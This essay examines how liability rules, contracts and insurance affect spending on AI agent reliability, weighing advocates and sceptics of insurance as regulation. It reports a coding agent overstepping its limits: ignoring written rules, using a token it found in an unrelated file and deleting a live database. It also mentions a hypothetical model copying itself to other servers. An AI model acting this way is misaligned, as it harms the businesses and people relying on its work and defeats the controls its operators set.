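# Insurance, contracts and liability as drivers of investment in AI agent reliability

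## How an AI agent's error becomes somebody's cost

Liability law, contracts and insurance determine who pays when an AI agent makes a costly mistake. An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal in plain language, plans, and acts through software tools with little human supervision. It can edit files, place orders, quote prices to customers or change a live database, so its mistakes can do damage before anyone notices. Lawyers and economists have long treated the prospect of paying for an accident as a reason to prevent it. If that reasoning holds for agents, companies that expect to pay for errors will spend more on reliability, which here means doing the assigned task correctly and consistently, without even rare destructive errors. Much then depends on which company ends up paying, and this is hard to predict, as a deletion at a small software firm in April 2026 shows.

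### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use to manage reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a test copy of the software where developers try out changes. Cursor was running on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day.

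The agent ran into a login credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. The deletion required an API token, a string of characters that authorizes a request to another program. The agent found one that PocketOS kept in an unrelated file for managing web domains, and used it to send Railway a single delete command. The volume, which held the live database, was deleted in nine seconds.

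PocketOS had given the agent written rules against guessing and against destructive commands that the user had not requested. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, and the press called this a confession. Such a list is weak evidence of why the agent acted. ServiceNow, which sells software for controlling agents, published an account of a screen-sharing session with Crane. *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* says that a fluent explanation after the fact may have no causal link to the act, and recommends session logs instead.

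The backups disappeared along with the database, so PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping clients rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer clients were still paying for accounts that no longer existed in the restored database.

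The data was recovered, though many retellings leave the impression that it was lost for good. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed the recovery, which took about 30 minutes once Cooper got involved. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the restoration as apparently complete. The lasting loss was more than thirty hours of disruption and a weekend of emergency work, at PocketOS and at businesses that had never chosen to use a coding agent. Crane did not put a dollar figure on that loss in the post.

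### Who could have prevented it

Four positions matter in an agent's supply chain. The model provider, in this case Anthropic, trains the general-purpose model. The vendor builds an agent product on the model and sells it, as Cursor does. The deployer puts the agent to work, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists PocketOS in that role. Outsiders, such as the rental businesses and their customers, have no say over the agent. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides the companies in much the same way. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial stake in the growth of AI insurance.) Railway is not part of this chain because it supplied neither the model nor the agent, but its systems carried out the command.

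| Party | What it could have done | What the error cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (model provider) | Train the model to stop and ask before a destructive step | Bad publicity |
| Cursor (vendor) | Block destructive commands until a person approves | Bad publicity |
| Railway (cloud host) | Delay deletions; steer users to narrower tokens | Recovery work, bad publicity |
| PocketOS (deployer) | Keep the token out of reach; keep a separate recent backup | Over 30 hours of disruption, rebuilding work |
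| Rental businesses | Keep their own copy of bookings | Missing bookings, manual work |
| People renting cars | Nothing | Arriving to find no record of their booking |

Opinions differ on which of these precautions mattered most. In *The AI Didn't Go Rogue. Guardrails Were Never There*, Priebe (2026), a lawyer at Seyfarth Shaw, blames excessive permissions, badly placed backups and the lack of human approval, and puts very little blame on the model. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and put off discussing Anthropic's share. He also wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Railway disputes this. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that already existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token made the broadest one the easiest to get. By that account, PocketOS could have used a narrower token but had little reason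 to know that.

Railway's failure to delay API deletions is the clearest case of an inexpensive fix left undone. Customers who deleted a volume through its dashboard had 48 hours to reverse the decision, but deletions through the API, which programs use, took effect immediately. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer had lost a volume, and in the forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that API deletions were permanent and that the 48-hour window did not apply. Customers bore the cost of this gap until Railway extended the window to the API in the week after Crane's post, which had drawn millions of views.

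### How a loss moves

A loss stays with whoever suffers it unless a lawsuit, a contract or an insurance claim moves it to someone else. A rental business that lost a morning's trade could sue PocketOS, and PocketOS could sue Cursor, Railway or Anthropic. Crane wrote that his company had contacted legal counsel. A contract can settle in advance who bears a loss. It may include an indemnity, which is one party's promise to cover the other's losses or legal claims of a stated kind, or a liability cap, which limits what one party can owe the other. An insurance claim passes the loss to an insurer that has charged a premium for accepting it.

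These routes affect each other. An insurer that has paid a claim can usually pursue the party at fault in its customer's place, but it is bound by any limits in the customer's contract with that party. If PocketOS had agreed to cap a supplier's liability, its insurer could recover no more than that cap from the supplier.

Insurers sort losses by who suffers them. A first-party loss is damage to the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation, such as PocketOS's missing database. A third-party loss is harm to somebody else, who then claims against the policyholder. The same nine-second incident could cause both. Air Canada's loss was almost entirely third-party. Its customer service chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it after a customer brought a claim. A company's insurance policy may not cover even a first-party loss with an obvious cause. Infosecurity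 Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) observes that cyber insurance typically assumes an intruder, but at PocketOS the company's own agent caused the loss, using a valid token.

### Negligence, strict liability and the Hand formula

A lawsuit shifts a loss to the defendant only if the law makes the defendant responsible for it. Under negligence, a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused even if it was careful.

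What counts as reasonable care has a well-known economic reading. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor with nobody aboard, Judge Learned Hand weighed three quantities: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of the accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

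Under this formula, a party must take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. If the precaution reduces the risk without eliminating it, the right-hand side is the reduction in expected harm. Courts seldom have good enough figures to calculate this, and juries may reason in other ways, but the formula describes how a perfect negligence rule would work.

Suppose a company's agent performs one million tasks a year and makes a destructive error in 1 of every 100,000. At $200,000 each, those ten errors cause $2 million of harm a year. A fix costing $600,000 a year would halve the error rate, preventing $1 million of that harm. The Hand formula requires the fix because it costs less than the harm it prevents.

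Under strict liability the company pays $2 million without the fix and $1.6 million with it. The second figure consists of $600,000 for the fix and $1 million for the errors that remain. Under a perfectly enforced negligence rule it pays only for the fix, because it has taken due care, and the victims bear the remaining $1 million. The company therefore buys the fix under either rule. But a strictly liable company still pays $1 million a year for errors, so it has a reason to look for a better method, including one that no court would know to demand. It also has a reason to use the agent less where the risk outweighs the benefit. Trout and colleagues give the standard terms for these two responses, the level of care and the level of activity, of which negligence mainly affects the first.

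### When a fix pays

Real companies rarely face the whole bill. Some victims never sue. Others cannot prove what went wrong, or have signed a contract that limits their claim, or win against a company too poor to pay, which lawyers call judgment-proof. A company deciding whether to spend money on reliability will look only at the part of the loss that comes back to it. That gives a simple rule:

cost of the fix < expected loss avoided × share of that loss the company bears

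A company's share of the loss includes anything the error costs it, such as damages, refunds, higher premiums and lost customers. In the invented example, the fix costs $600,000 a year and avoids $1 million in losses, so a company that bears 60% of the loss breaks even. A company that bears 30% would spend $600,000 to save $300,000, and will not do so unless it has some other motive. Society would still be $400,000 better off each year if the company paid for the fix.

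A company's position in the supply chain matters as much as its share of the loss. Suppose the deployer bears 70% of the loss, the vendor 25% and the model provider 5%. The deployer has enough reason to pay for a fix, but cannot carry it out if it means retraining the model. The provider can retrain the model, but would save only $50,000 on this one customer. The deployer could offer to pay for the work, but a small customer has little chance of negotiating changes to a model that thousands of others use.

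Scale strengthens a provider's incentive to invest, because improving its model helps every deployer at once. If twenty deployers like the one in the example use the same model, and a single $600,000 fix halves the error rate for all of them, the fix avoids $20 million of harm. The provider breaks even if it would otherwise have borne just 3% of that harm. A small share of the loss can therefore be enough to justify the provider's investment, provided that some share reaches it and that one fix works for all customers. As the PocketOS case illustrates, one fix may not work for everyone, because a rule against touching production systems is easy to state for one company's servers but much harder to build into a general-purpose model.

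### What insurance does to the sum

An insured company may take less care to avoid losses because somebody else bears them, a tendency called moral hazard. If the company in the example bought full cover at a premium that never changed, the $600,000 fix would save it nothing.

Insurers have two main remedies. One is a deductible, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before cover begins. With a deductible of $50,000 per error, the company would bear a quarter of the loss, and the fix would save it $250,000, still too little. The other is to charge careful customers less. If the insurer cut the premium by a further $350,000 for companies that had installed the fix, the company would break even again. For this to work, the insurer has to know that the fix exists, that it reduces losses and that the customer has kept it switched on.

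When an insurer cannot tell risky customers from safe ones, it faces a separate problem called adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers buy the most insurance. Trout and colleagues describe two voice agents that both give financial advice and look alike on paper, though only one has output filters and proper human oversight. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the careful company expects losses of $2 million a year and the careless one $4 million. An insurer that sees no difference must charge each about $3 million to cover its claims. The careful company may go without insurance, leaving the insurer with a customer whose expected claims exceed the premium. The insurer then has to raise its price, and the careful company has gained nothing from its precautions.

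These calculations measure the loss, not how badly the agent behaved. Railway's 48-hour window would have made the PocketOS deletion a minor nuisance, but the agent would still have picked up a credential nobody had given it and used it, against written instructions, to delete something nobody had mentioned. Some damage also never leads to a claim for money. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that another coding agent deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* concerns the loss of a year of lecture notes, which have no market price.

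The effect of liability, contracts and insurance on agent safety therefore depends on whether a company that can improve the agent bears enough of the loss to justify paying for the improvement. It also depends on whether the losses that courts, customers and insurers count are the ones that matter for safety.

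## The case that insurers will make agents safer

A company that bears too little of a loss has too little reason to prevent it. Some scholars and entrepreneurs think insurers can provide the missing incentive. An insurer that covers an agent's errors loses money on each one, and it can charge careful customers less or refuse to cover careless ones.

### Insurance as outsourced regulation

The argument that insurance can prevent accidents predates AI agents. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue made it in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), whereas economists have often treated insurance as a cause of carelessness. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that safety standards depend on information, and that insurers have better reasons than governments to collect it. A government agency inspects a small sample of what an industry does and loses no money if its standards are wrong. A court sees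 only the evidence that the parties bring. An insurer that misjudges a risk pays for the mistake in claims or loses customers to a rival with a better price.

Insurers can also regulate more flexibly than agencies, which usually have to decide whether to require a precaution of everyone. An insurer can charge a higher premium to companies that don't take the precaution, so that those that can take it cheaply will do so and the rest will pay more. Where the law requires only reasonable care, an insurer can tell its customer what to install. But Ben-Shahar and Logue wrote that the profit motive "is not a panacea" and that insurers' interests sometimes diverge from society's.

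### The advocates and their employer

Several leading advocates of applying this idea to AI work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells both the certification and the insurance. AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in seed funding. Its backers include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). The company certifies agents against a technical standard, AIUC-1, with periodic audits. Its co-founders call the combination of certification and insurance "AI confidence infrastructure" in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution.

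Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, was Anthropic's first product and commercial hire. In the Cosmos Institute interview *What Will You Build For*, Kvist argues that security and progress support each other, because customers who trust AI buy more of it, which pays for its development. Kvist also expects AI to advance faster than governments can respond, which would leave more of the work to markets. The interview discloses that Cosmos Ventures has invested in AIUC.

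The most detailed argument comes from Cristian Trout, a research fellow at AIUC. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists that affiliation and states that AIUC did not fund the research. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) also discloses the job and states that the research was finished before the job began. *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, identifies Trout as a consultant to AIUC and the other two as its co-founders. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, has 37 authors, four of whom work for AIUC. The others include staff of insurers, brokers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, and a note says that authors other than Trout do not necessarily endorse every claim.

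These disclosures are clear, but the interest they disclose remains. However, Ben-Shahar and Logue made the general argument long before AIUC existed, and some of Trout's conclusions are inconvenient for the company. For example, Trout advises against requiring a wide range of AI businesses to insure against everyday harms, though such a rule would probably bring AIUC customers. AIUC's selling point, that certified agents are safer, is the claim that most needs outside evidence.

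### Why an insurer would want fewer accidents

Trout gives four motives, and the simplest is price. The company in the earlier example could spend $600,000 a year on a fix that prevents $1 million of losses. An insurer that covers those losses in full could require the fix and cut the premium by $900,000. The customer would be $300,000 better off, the insurer would keep $100,000, and a rival that did not require the fix would struggle to match the price.

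Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from every loss it prevents. It also benefits when losses vary less from year to year, because it must hold capital against bad years and can cover more customers with the same capital if the worst years are less costly.

Insurers also advise clients on managing risk, and large companies often choose an insurer partly for that advice. A young vendor can show a certificate or proof of insurance to businesses that doubt its agent. Trout believes this lack of trust is driving the boom in AI insurance start-ups.

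Finally, insurers look for customers likely to cost less in claims than they pay in premiums, which gives them a reason to study how an applicant tests and supervises its agents. But choosing careful customers prevents accidents only if the companies turned away need insurance badly enough to improve.

### What an insurer can do about it

An insurer's most direct tool is to make safeguards a condition of cover. Cyber insurers commonly refuse customers that do not use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. Trout suggests that AI insurers could similarly require defences against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read. A company in PocketOS's position might have to keep a separate backup and require a person to approve deletions.

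Discounts leave the choice to the customer, and they can reward precautions that also help other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue give the example of a hidden device for tracking stolen cars. Thieves cannot tell which cars have one, so each device also protects the neighbours' cars. A driver has no reason to pay for that wider benefit, but an insurer that covers many of the cars has a reason to. Insurers commonly gave 20% discounts to drivers who installed the device.

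An insurer that sets premiums based on a company's precautions has to check them, by auditing the company or testing the agent. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that an insurer has a stronger reason to be accurate than a verifier with no money at stake, because the insurer pays the claims. For this reason, it proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance.

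Trout notes that even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size suggests. An insurer can also refuse a claim if the customer was grossly negligent or lied on its application. According to Ben-Shahar and Logue, this power to refuse claims saves insurers from investigating every applicant. They can accept most answers on trust and look closely only at customers who later make a claim. With an AI agent, the session logs might show whether the approval step promised in the application was switched on.

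### Trout's model of the net effect

Some of this effort only offsets the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout's model separates that part from the rest. It starts from the ideal level of care, where one more dollar spent on precautions would prevent exactly one dollar of harm. Some accidents still happen at that level, because preventing them would cost more than the harm they cause.

Real companies usually miss the ideal because of what Trout calls distortions, such as competitive pressure or overconfidence. Insurance then adds moral hazard, which lowers care further, while the insurer's conditions, discounts and checks push it back up. Trout draws this as a diagram without numbers. With invented figures for one company's annual spending on safety, it might look like this:

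| Step | Change | Spending on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal level of care | – | $10 million |
| Distortions | −$4 million | $6 million |
| Moral hazard from insurance | −$2 million | $4 million |
| Insurer's corrective effort | +$5 million | $9 million |

The company would spend $6 million without insurance and $9 million with it. Trout calls such an improvement a net regulatory effect. If the insurer's effort had added only $1 million, the company would have spent $5 million and been safer uninsured. Insurance therefore helps only if the insurer's effort outweighs the moral hazard.

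In Trout's model, an insurer cannot improve on a company that already takes the ideal amount of care, so the case for insurance depends on showing that AI companies take too little. Trout does not try to measure how far they fall short or how much insurers would correct this, so the model does not predict how much insurance would help.

The model depends on existing law. If the law does not make a company pay for some kind of harm, its liability insurer will not pay for it either, and has no financial reason to prevent it.

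### Why AI companies might take too little care

Trout finds several distortions among frontier AI companies, most of them model providers, including a race for market share. OpenAI, for example, spent an estimated $5 billion or more on research and development in 2024, about one and a half times its revenue. Competition encourages companies to reduce everyday errors, such as invented facts, because doing so helps them win customers. Trout argues that they neglect work on preventing rare disasters, which brings no such reward.

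As evidence, Trout cites reports that companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority, though the survey does not measure how far spending fell below the ideal.

Safety research also benefits a company's rivals, which can copy much of the result without sharing the cost. An insurer that covers several of these companies would gain from fewer claims at all of them, so it has more reason than any one company to pay for research they can share.

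Reputation creates a similar problem. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, public and regulatory backlash hit the whole American nuclear industry. A comparable AI accident could hurt careful companies along with the one at fault. Each company therefore benefits from the others' precautions and can save money by skimping on its own.

Trout's remaining concern is overconfidence among founders. Venture capital rewards founders who take large risks, and those most willing to race ahead may be the ones who most underestimate the danger. Insurers have more practice with rare disasters, partly because regulators make them prepare. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year of foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence. Trout is less concerned that AI companies, at least the largest ones, could not pay for the harm they cause.

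These arguments are strongest for catastrophes that harm outsiders. Trout sees much less room for insurers to reduce small, frequent failures that harm customers, because market pressure already discourages such failures. The PocketOS deletion was small by comparison and mainly hurt a customer and its clients, so the arguments give less reason to expect that insurance will stop agents from deleting databases.

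### Premiums that ignore precautions

Insurers may be unable to tell a careful AI company from a careless one. Trout argues that insurance can still help if premiums cover total losses and rise with the amount of activity. An insurer could base premiums on a company's size, its industry and how much it uses its agents, all of which are easier to check than the quality of its safeguards.

The agent in the earlier example caused an average of $2 of harm per task. If the insurer charges $2 per task, the company will stop using the agent for tasks that bring in only $1.50 and keep using it for tasks that bring in more than $2. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare such a premium to a tax on harm, paid in advance.

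Such a premium still gives the company no reason to buy the $600,000 fix. Trout expects that the industry as a whole could lower its premiums by proving that its technology is safer. But the free-rider problem remains, because a single company would pay the full cost of its fix and receive only a small part of the saving.

The premium may have little effect even on the level of activity. A company that already expects to pay for all the harm it causes faces an average cost of $2 per task with or without insurance. Trout's 2025 article accepts that if accurate premiums were an insurer's only influence, companies racing for market share would face much the same trade-off as before. Crude pricing helps most with companies that ignore distant losses or could not pay for them, because it turns a possible future bill into a certain one this year.

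### What the argument needs

Insurers can reward careful customers only if they can tell which ones are careful. CSIS, a Washington think tank, says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot currently tell which models their customers run or whether the controls those customers claim to have exist. Underwriters may also be too trusting. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, considered their customers' management of AI risk adequate. In a separate survey, only one in five businesses said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the contrast suggests that insurers are not monitoring their customers closely.

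Trout thinks insurers can learn to do better. Cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires, and now scan their customers' systems continuously. AI agents are also cheap to test by red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Insurers need to work quickly because the length of task that agents can complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months, so claims from a year ago may be a poor guide to the risks of current agents.

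The insurer also has to think that examining an agent closely is worth the effort. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies covering more than about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention, while small customers usually get standard terms. When a risk is new, insurers often sell limited cover and learn from later claims what it costs. A small vendor could therefore buy insurance without anyone examining its agent closely.

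Clear liability matters because, when fault is open to argument, an insurer may save more by contesting it than by preventing accidents. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, at least for catastrophes. Under negligence, courts often compare a company's conduct with the usual practice in its industry. An insurer that covered the whole industry would want its worst customers to reach that standard but would have little reason to raise it, since a higher standard could expose all its customers to more claims.

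An insurer can influence only the companies that buy its policies. Overconfident founders are among the least likely to buy one, and the largest technology companies can insure themselves through their own subsidiaries. Trout therefore does not expect the market alone to produce the full benefit, and calls on governments to require more transparency, clarify liability and consider making insurance compulsory for catastrophic risks.

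## The case that insurers will reduce lawsuits and not risk

Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and Josephine Wolff, a professor of cybersecurity policy at Tufts University, expect insurers to do little to make most AI systems safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025) and *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), they accept that insurers will cover AI companies and can stay solvent, but argue that insurers can do both without making any customer's agent safer.

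In 2022, Schwarcz and Kenneth Abraham, a scholar of insurance law, published a general critique of regulation by insurance. They argued that the precautions an insurer demands are not all gains in safety, because much of what insurers do only offsets moral hazard, which they called damage control. In the earlier table, for example, the first $2 million of the insurer's effort only returned the company's safety spending to its uninsured level.

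They also doubted that competing insurers would go much further, as Trout explains. Suppose an insurer pays for research into how to stop agents deleting databases and teaches the method to its customers. A rival that spent nothing on the research can then offer those safer customers a lower premium. Some customers may even decide they no longer need insurance.

### Why careful companies may pay the same premium

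Schwarcz and Wolff apply this scepticism to AI, drawing on more than two decades of cyber insurance. They start with the lack of data on AI failures. The law does not require companies to report most of these failures, and a company that admits to one risks lawsuits and damage to its reputation. The public therefore hears mainly about failures that nobody could hide. Air Canada's chatbot error became public because a customer brought a claim, and the PocketOS deletion became public because Crane chose to write about it. These cases are of little use for estimating how often agents fail unnoticed.

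An insurer sees its own customers' claims, but Schwarcz and Wolff warn that it may avoid recording the details because people suing the customer might obtain the records and use them as evidence. Any data the insurer does collect may soon be out of date, because the technology changes quickly.

Insurers also struggle to judge a customer's precautions. Cyber insurers rely heavily on questionnaires, and a company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication even if it forgot to enable it on some old accounts. An insurer might ask whether a company forbids its agents to run destructive commands. PocketOS could have answered yes, because it had given its agent a written rule. But somebody would have had to search the company's systems to find the token in the unrelated file.

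Most insurers lack the staff for that kind of inspection. They could hire a technology firm, but Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and customers to resist anything intrusive. An insurer that requires a thorough inspection may lose the sale to a competitor with a shorter form. AI losses also fall under many kinds of policy, which makes it harder for insurers to build expertise in one place.

Insurers that cannot see what precautions a company takes set its premium by revenue and industry. A software company that spends $100,000 a year on separate backups and human approval of deletions then pays the same premium as a careless competitor of its size. The precautions prevent some losses that its policy doesn't cover, but the insurer keeps the savings on covered losses. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that companies learn from such premiums that spending on safety isn't worth the money.

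An insurer needs its premiums to cover its claims in total, which it can do without knowing which of its customers are careful. This is a serious problem for the argument in AI Frontiers that insurers will assess risk accurately because they pay the claims.

### Which safeguards to demand

Instead of offering a discount, an insurer could refuse to cover companies that lack a particular safeguard. It would need to know which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff write that cyber insurers often don't know this, partly because the lawyers who oversee investigations sometimes prefer to leave no record of which protections were in place. Schwarcz and Wolff also see little agreement on AI safeguards beyond broad ideas such as audits and red-teaming. An insurer might therefore require the wrong safeguards, or symbolic ones that look good in court.

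They support this with two surveys from 2025. In one, by Accenture, only 20% of companies were confident they could secure their generative AI models against cyber risks. In the other, by IBM, 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those had no access controls on their AI systems. Both surveys concern security, which is only part of reliability. The 97% figure suggests that many companies lack a basic protection that an insurer could easily specify, although it doesn't show how many companies without a breach lacked it.

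At PocketOS, a separate recent backup would have prevented most of the damage, and an insurer could have asked for one without any new research. The sceptics have a stronger case about the model itself, because nobody can tell an insurer which training method will reliably make a model stop and ask before it deletes something.

### Why lawyers can be a better investment than safety

A liability insurer can save money by preventing harm or by making its customer's responsibility harder to prove. The most damaging part of the sceptics' case is that insurers may do the latter. Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will help customers "limit their liability but not actually reduce their risk exposure".

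The company in the earlier example shows how this could happen. Its agent causes $2 million of harm a year, and a $600,000 fix would halve that. Suppose all the harm falls on outsiders and the insurer would normally pay for all of it. Suppose also that, for $200,000 a year, lawyers could keep enough evidence from claimants to cut payouts by 60%. In the table, the insurer bears the cost of the fix, since it could pay for the fix through a lower premium.

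| What the insurer pays for | Cost of the measure | Harm to outsiders | Claims paid | Insurer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| The fix | $600,000 | $1 million | $1 million | $1.6 million |
| The lawyers | $200,000 | $2 million | $800,000 | $1 million |
| Both | $800,000 | $1 million | $400,000 | $1.2 million |

Hiring lawyers is the cheapest choice, and it makes the fix unprofitable. It reduces what the fix would save in claims from $1 million to $400,000, which is less than the fix costs. The agent goes on causing $2 million of harm a year, and its victims bear $1.2 million of it.

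Legal caution can also stop a company from learning from its failures. After an agent deletes a database, the company needs a frank account of how the agent got access and why nobody had to approve the command. But that account would also help anyone who sued the company for negligence. Trout acknowledges that lawyers hired by cyber insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked.

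Trout calls reducing lawsuits instead of risk the most severe way regulation by insurance can fail, and accepts that lawyers are sometimes "a safer investment" for an insurer than safety. Trout also cites a 2015 study by Shauhin Talesh of insurance against discrimination claims, which found that insurers mostly coached employers on avoiding lawsuits. Courts can also hold insurers liable if they take on a serious role in reducing a customer's risks and do it badly, which gives them another reason to hold back from safety work.

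The strength of this incentive depends on the law and the type of cover. Under strict liability, hiding evidence of carelessness achieves less. If the lawyers in the example could cut payouts by only 10%, they would save no more than they cost, and the fix would be the better investment. The incentive is also weaker for first-party losses, such as a company's claim for its own deleted database, because there is no outside claimant to defeat. The insurer may still dispute whether the policy covers the loss, but otherwise it saves money only if the loss is smaller or never happens.

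### Why cars are different from agents

Schwarcz and Wolff think insurance can work for some AI risks. In *Managing AI Risks*, an interview with the economics publication EconoFact, Wolff (2026) calls self-driving cars a good candidate. Cars crash often, almost every crash produces an insurance claim, and it is easy to tell whether a computer was driving. Insurers could learn from the claims whether the software performs badly at night or on roads with faint lane markings, and then require tests for those conditions. They would also have great influence, because few people would buy a car they couldn't insure. Wolff also considers AI-enabled medical devices relatively suitable.

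Schwarcz and Wolff count many agent errors among the risks that insurers are poorly placed to reduce. An agent may quote a wrong price, order supplies that nobody wanted or send money to the wrong account. These errors vary more than car crashes, and outsiders seldom see them. Sometimes nobody can establish what part AI played. The victim of a cyberattack, for instance, may never learn whether an AI system wrote the malicious software.

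Rare malfunctions pose a different problem, since there may never be enough of them to analyse. Schwarcz and Wolff mention only one exception for narrow uses, the performance guarantee, which is insurance that pays if a product does not perform as promised. A few insurers have sold it for years. It can work where companies have used AI for some time for a well-defined job, but it does not cover the wider safety risks that advocates hope insurers will manage.

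Agents may be more like cars than this suggests. A customer service agent that handles a million similar conversations a year could make plenty of errors to study, and its logs may describe each one in more detail than a crash report would. But the vendor or deployer holds those logs, and the insurer sees them only if its customer agrees to share them. For common errors, then, the data may exist but insurers may lack access to it. For an event such as the PocketOS deletion, which depended on how one company had set up its tokens and backups, insurers might find few comparable cases even with full access to the logs.

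### Reporting as an alternative

Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require companies to report AI harms and to audit and test their systems, instead of waiting for lawsuits and insurers to bring this about. They welcomed California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, because it emphasizes transparency over liability. They concede that regulators don't know which safeguards work either. But a regulator can demand information from a whole industry, including companies that have no insurance, and use it to compare safeguards.

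EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that cyber insurers' safety recommendations improved as incidents accumulated, and argues that disclosure rules could let insurers price and manage more kinds of AI risk. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* is less hopeful, claiming that insurance almost certainly won't make AI safer.

The benefit depends on who has to report. A rule that applies only to large AI developers will miss most of the errors that happen inside their customers' businesses. To learn about another incident like the one at PocketOS, a regulator would need reports from deployers or vendors, many of them small companies for which the paperwork would be a real burden.

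### Trout's replies

Trout replied to Schwarcz and Wolff in January 2026. Trout argues that every new risk lacks a loss history, so the lack of one doesn't show how well insurers will eventually manage it. Insurers faced the same problem with nuclear power. Testers can cheaply make a live AI system fail and see what happens, which nobody could do with a reactor. Insurers also already know the cost of some consequences, such as a copyright lawsuit or a public relations scandal.

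Trout takes the speed of change more seriously, since a safeguard that works on this year's agents may not work on next year's. But cyber insurers also face attackers who adapt to each new defence, whereas many AI failures are accidents. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that accidents should in theory be easier to predict, but they think the pace of AI development cancels most of that advantage.

Testing only partly answers the objection. An insurer could learn more about an agent from a test than from a questionnaire, but a busy insurer might not pay for one, and a customer might not put up with one when a rival insurer asks for less. A test of the model alone would also have missed the misplaced token at PocketOS.

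### Where the two sides agree

The two sides disagree less than the titles of the articles suggest. Both accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm and that specialized insurers can be good at reducing it. Both expect crude premiums to cover insurers' total costs. They also agree that companies and insurers can hide evidence of failures, and that transparency rules would help. Neither side expects the market to solve the problem without public policy.

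They come closest to agreeing on everyday errors. Trout expects the broad insurance requirement mentioned earlier to do "little if anything" to improve welfare, and has more hope for insurers set up specifically for catastrophic risks.

Sceptics can accept that AI is insurable. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that insurers will meet the demand for AI cover, as they did for earlier kinds of liability. Abraham also co-wrote the 2022 critique. The two positions are compatible because insurers may pay every valid claim for an agent's mistakes without making further mistakes less likely.

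The remaining dispute is largely about facts. Schwarcz and Wolff think competition will keep insurers from examining agents closely, and that AI insurers will repeat the failure of cyber insurance. Trout thinks cheap testing and continuous monitoring can overcome this competitive pressure, and that AI insurers can learn from cyber insurance's slow start. It is also unclear whether premiums that ignore precautions will be large enough to discourage reckless expansion, as Trout expects. The strength of the argument about lawyers depends on how often the law lets a company escape paying for harm its agent has caused.

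## The case that catastrophic harm needs its own rules

Advocates and sceptics of AI insurance mostly argue about accidents that a company or its insurer could pay for. Other writers worry more about accidents too large for either to cover. Trout suggests, for example, that a coding agent could introduce a bug into a core technology platform and cause widespread shutdowns, or that a model still in testing could copy itself to other servers and commit several major cybercrimes before anyone stopped it. Some researchers also fear AI-assisted biological attacks and systems that escape human control altogether.

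These writers argue that ordinary liability gives companies too little reason to guard against harm on that scale, and that private insurers will cover only a small part of the losses. They want special rules, ranging from larger damages in smaller cases to state-backed insurance.

### A company can lose only what it has

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can't pay more than $10 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year, a tenth of the expected harm.

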